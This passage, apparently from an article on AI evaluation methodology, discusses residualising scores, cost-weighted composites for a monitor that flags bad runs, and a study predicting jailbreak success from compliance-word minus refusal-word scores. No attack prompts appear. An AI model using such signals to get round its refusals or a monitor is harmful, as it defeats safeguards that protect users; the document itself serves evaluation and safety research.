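The results were worse when Weon and Kang could not control the surface features. In one test, a model scored sentences by how well they answered a question. They measured the model's AUC (the ROC-AUC used in *GRADE*) for separating sentences that contain the answer from those that don't. Residualisation raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.882 on examples where surface features were misleading, but lowered it from 0.932 to 0.836 over all examples. Sentences that share words with a question often do answer it, so subtracting the effect of shared words removed useful information.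 Reporting only the first result would have made residualisation look like an improvement, even though it lowered the AUC overall.

In a simulation, each score combined true quality, a surface feature and noise. The adjustment raised the AUC from 0.783 to 0.951 when quality and the surface feature were uncorrelated, but lowered it from 0.933 to 0.737 when their correlation was 0.8. Some cases where the adjustment did as much harm passed every check that Weon and Kang had designed to run beforehand. They recommend reporting any gain on the selected examples together with the loss over all examples, and never replacing the raw score with the adjusted one.

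Their advice also applies to adjusting safety scores for capability. The adjusted score can help diagnose a problem, but someone deciding whether to deploy a model still needs to know how often it complies with dangerous requests.

### When a composite is justified

Combining components makes sense when the cost of each kind of error is known. The monitor's two versions had the same g-mean², but the first missed 10 bad runs and raised 360 false alarms, while the second missed 40 and raised 90. If a miss costs $100 and a false alarm costs $5, the first version's errors cost $2,800 and the second's cost $4,450. If a miss costs only $20, the totals are $2,000 and $1,250. The first version is better whenever a miss costs more than nine times as much as a false alarm. Unlike g-mean², this composite has weights that people can defend or dispute, and it accounts for how common bad runs are.

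A ratio is also justified when it is the quantity of interest, such as a buyer's cost per solved task, but the evaluator still has to calculate it from totals. If an agent spends $10 to solve ten tasks in one session and $10 to solve one task in another, the cost per solved task is $20/11, or about $1.82. Averaging the two sessions' ratios gives $5.50, which is not what the buyer paid per solved task. Publishing the total cost and the number of solved tasks prevents this confusion and lets readers see whether a change came from cheaper runs or more successes.

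A difference can also be more informative than either of its parts if it cancels noise they share. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict whether an attempt to jailbreak a model would succeed. While the model wrote its answer, they tracked the scores it assigned to words typical of compliance, such as "Sure", and of refusal, such as "Sorry". Their measure is the average compliance score minus the average refusal score.

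The two averages had a correlation of 0.979 because both rose and fell with the overall scale of the model's word scores. If they varied equally, subtracting one from the other would remove about 96% of the variance of either. What remained was more useful than what it removed:

| Measure, averaged over the answer | AUC for predicting a successful jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Compliance words alone | 0.518 |
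| Refusal words alone | 0.622 |
| Average of the two (the shared part) | 0.594 |
| Compliance minus refusal | 0.787 |

Part of this advantage came from differences between models. When Park and colleagues standardised the scores within each model, refusal words alone reached 0.718 and the difference reached 0.806, so the gap between them shrank from 0.165 to 0.088. With only the first five tokens of each answer, the difference had the highest AUC in six of ten combinations of model and attack, and one of its components did better in the other four. Still, a composite needs comparisons like these to justify it, because there would have been no reason to subtract anything if refusal words alone had predicted jailbreaks just as well.
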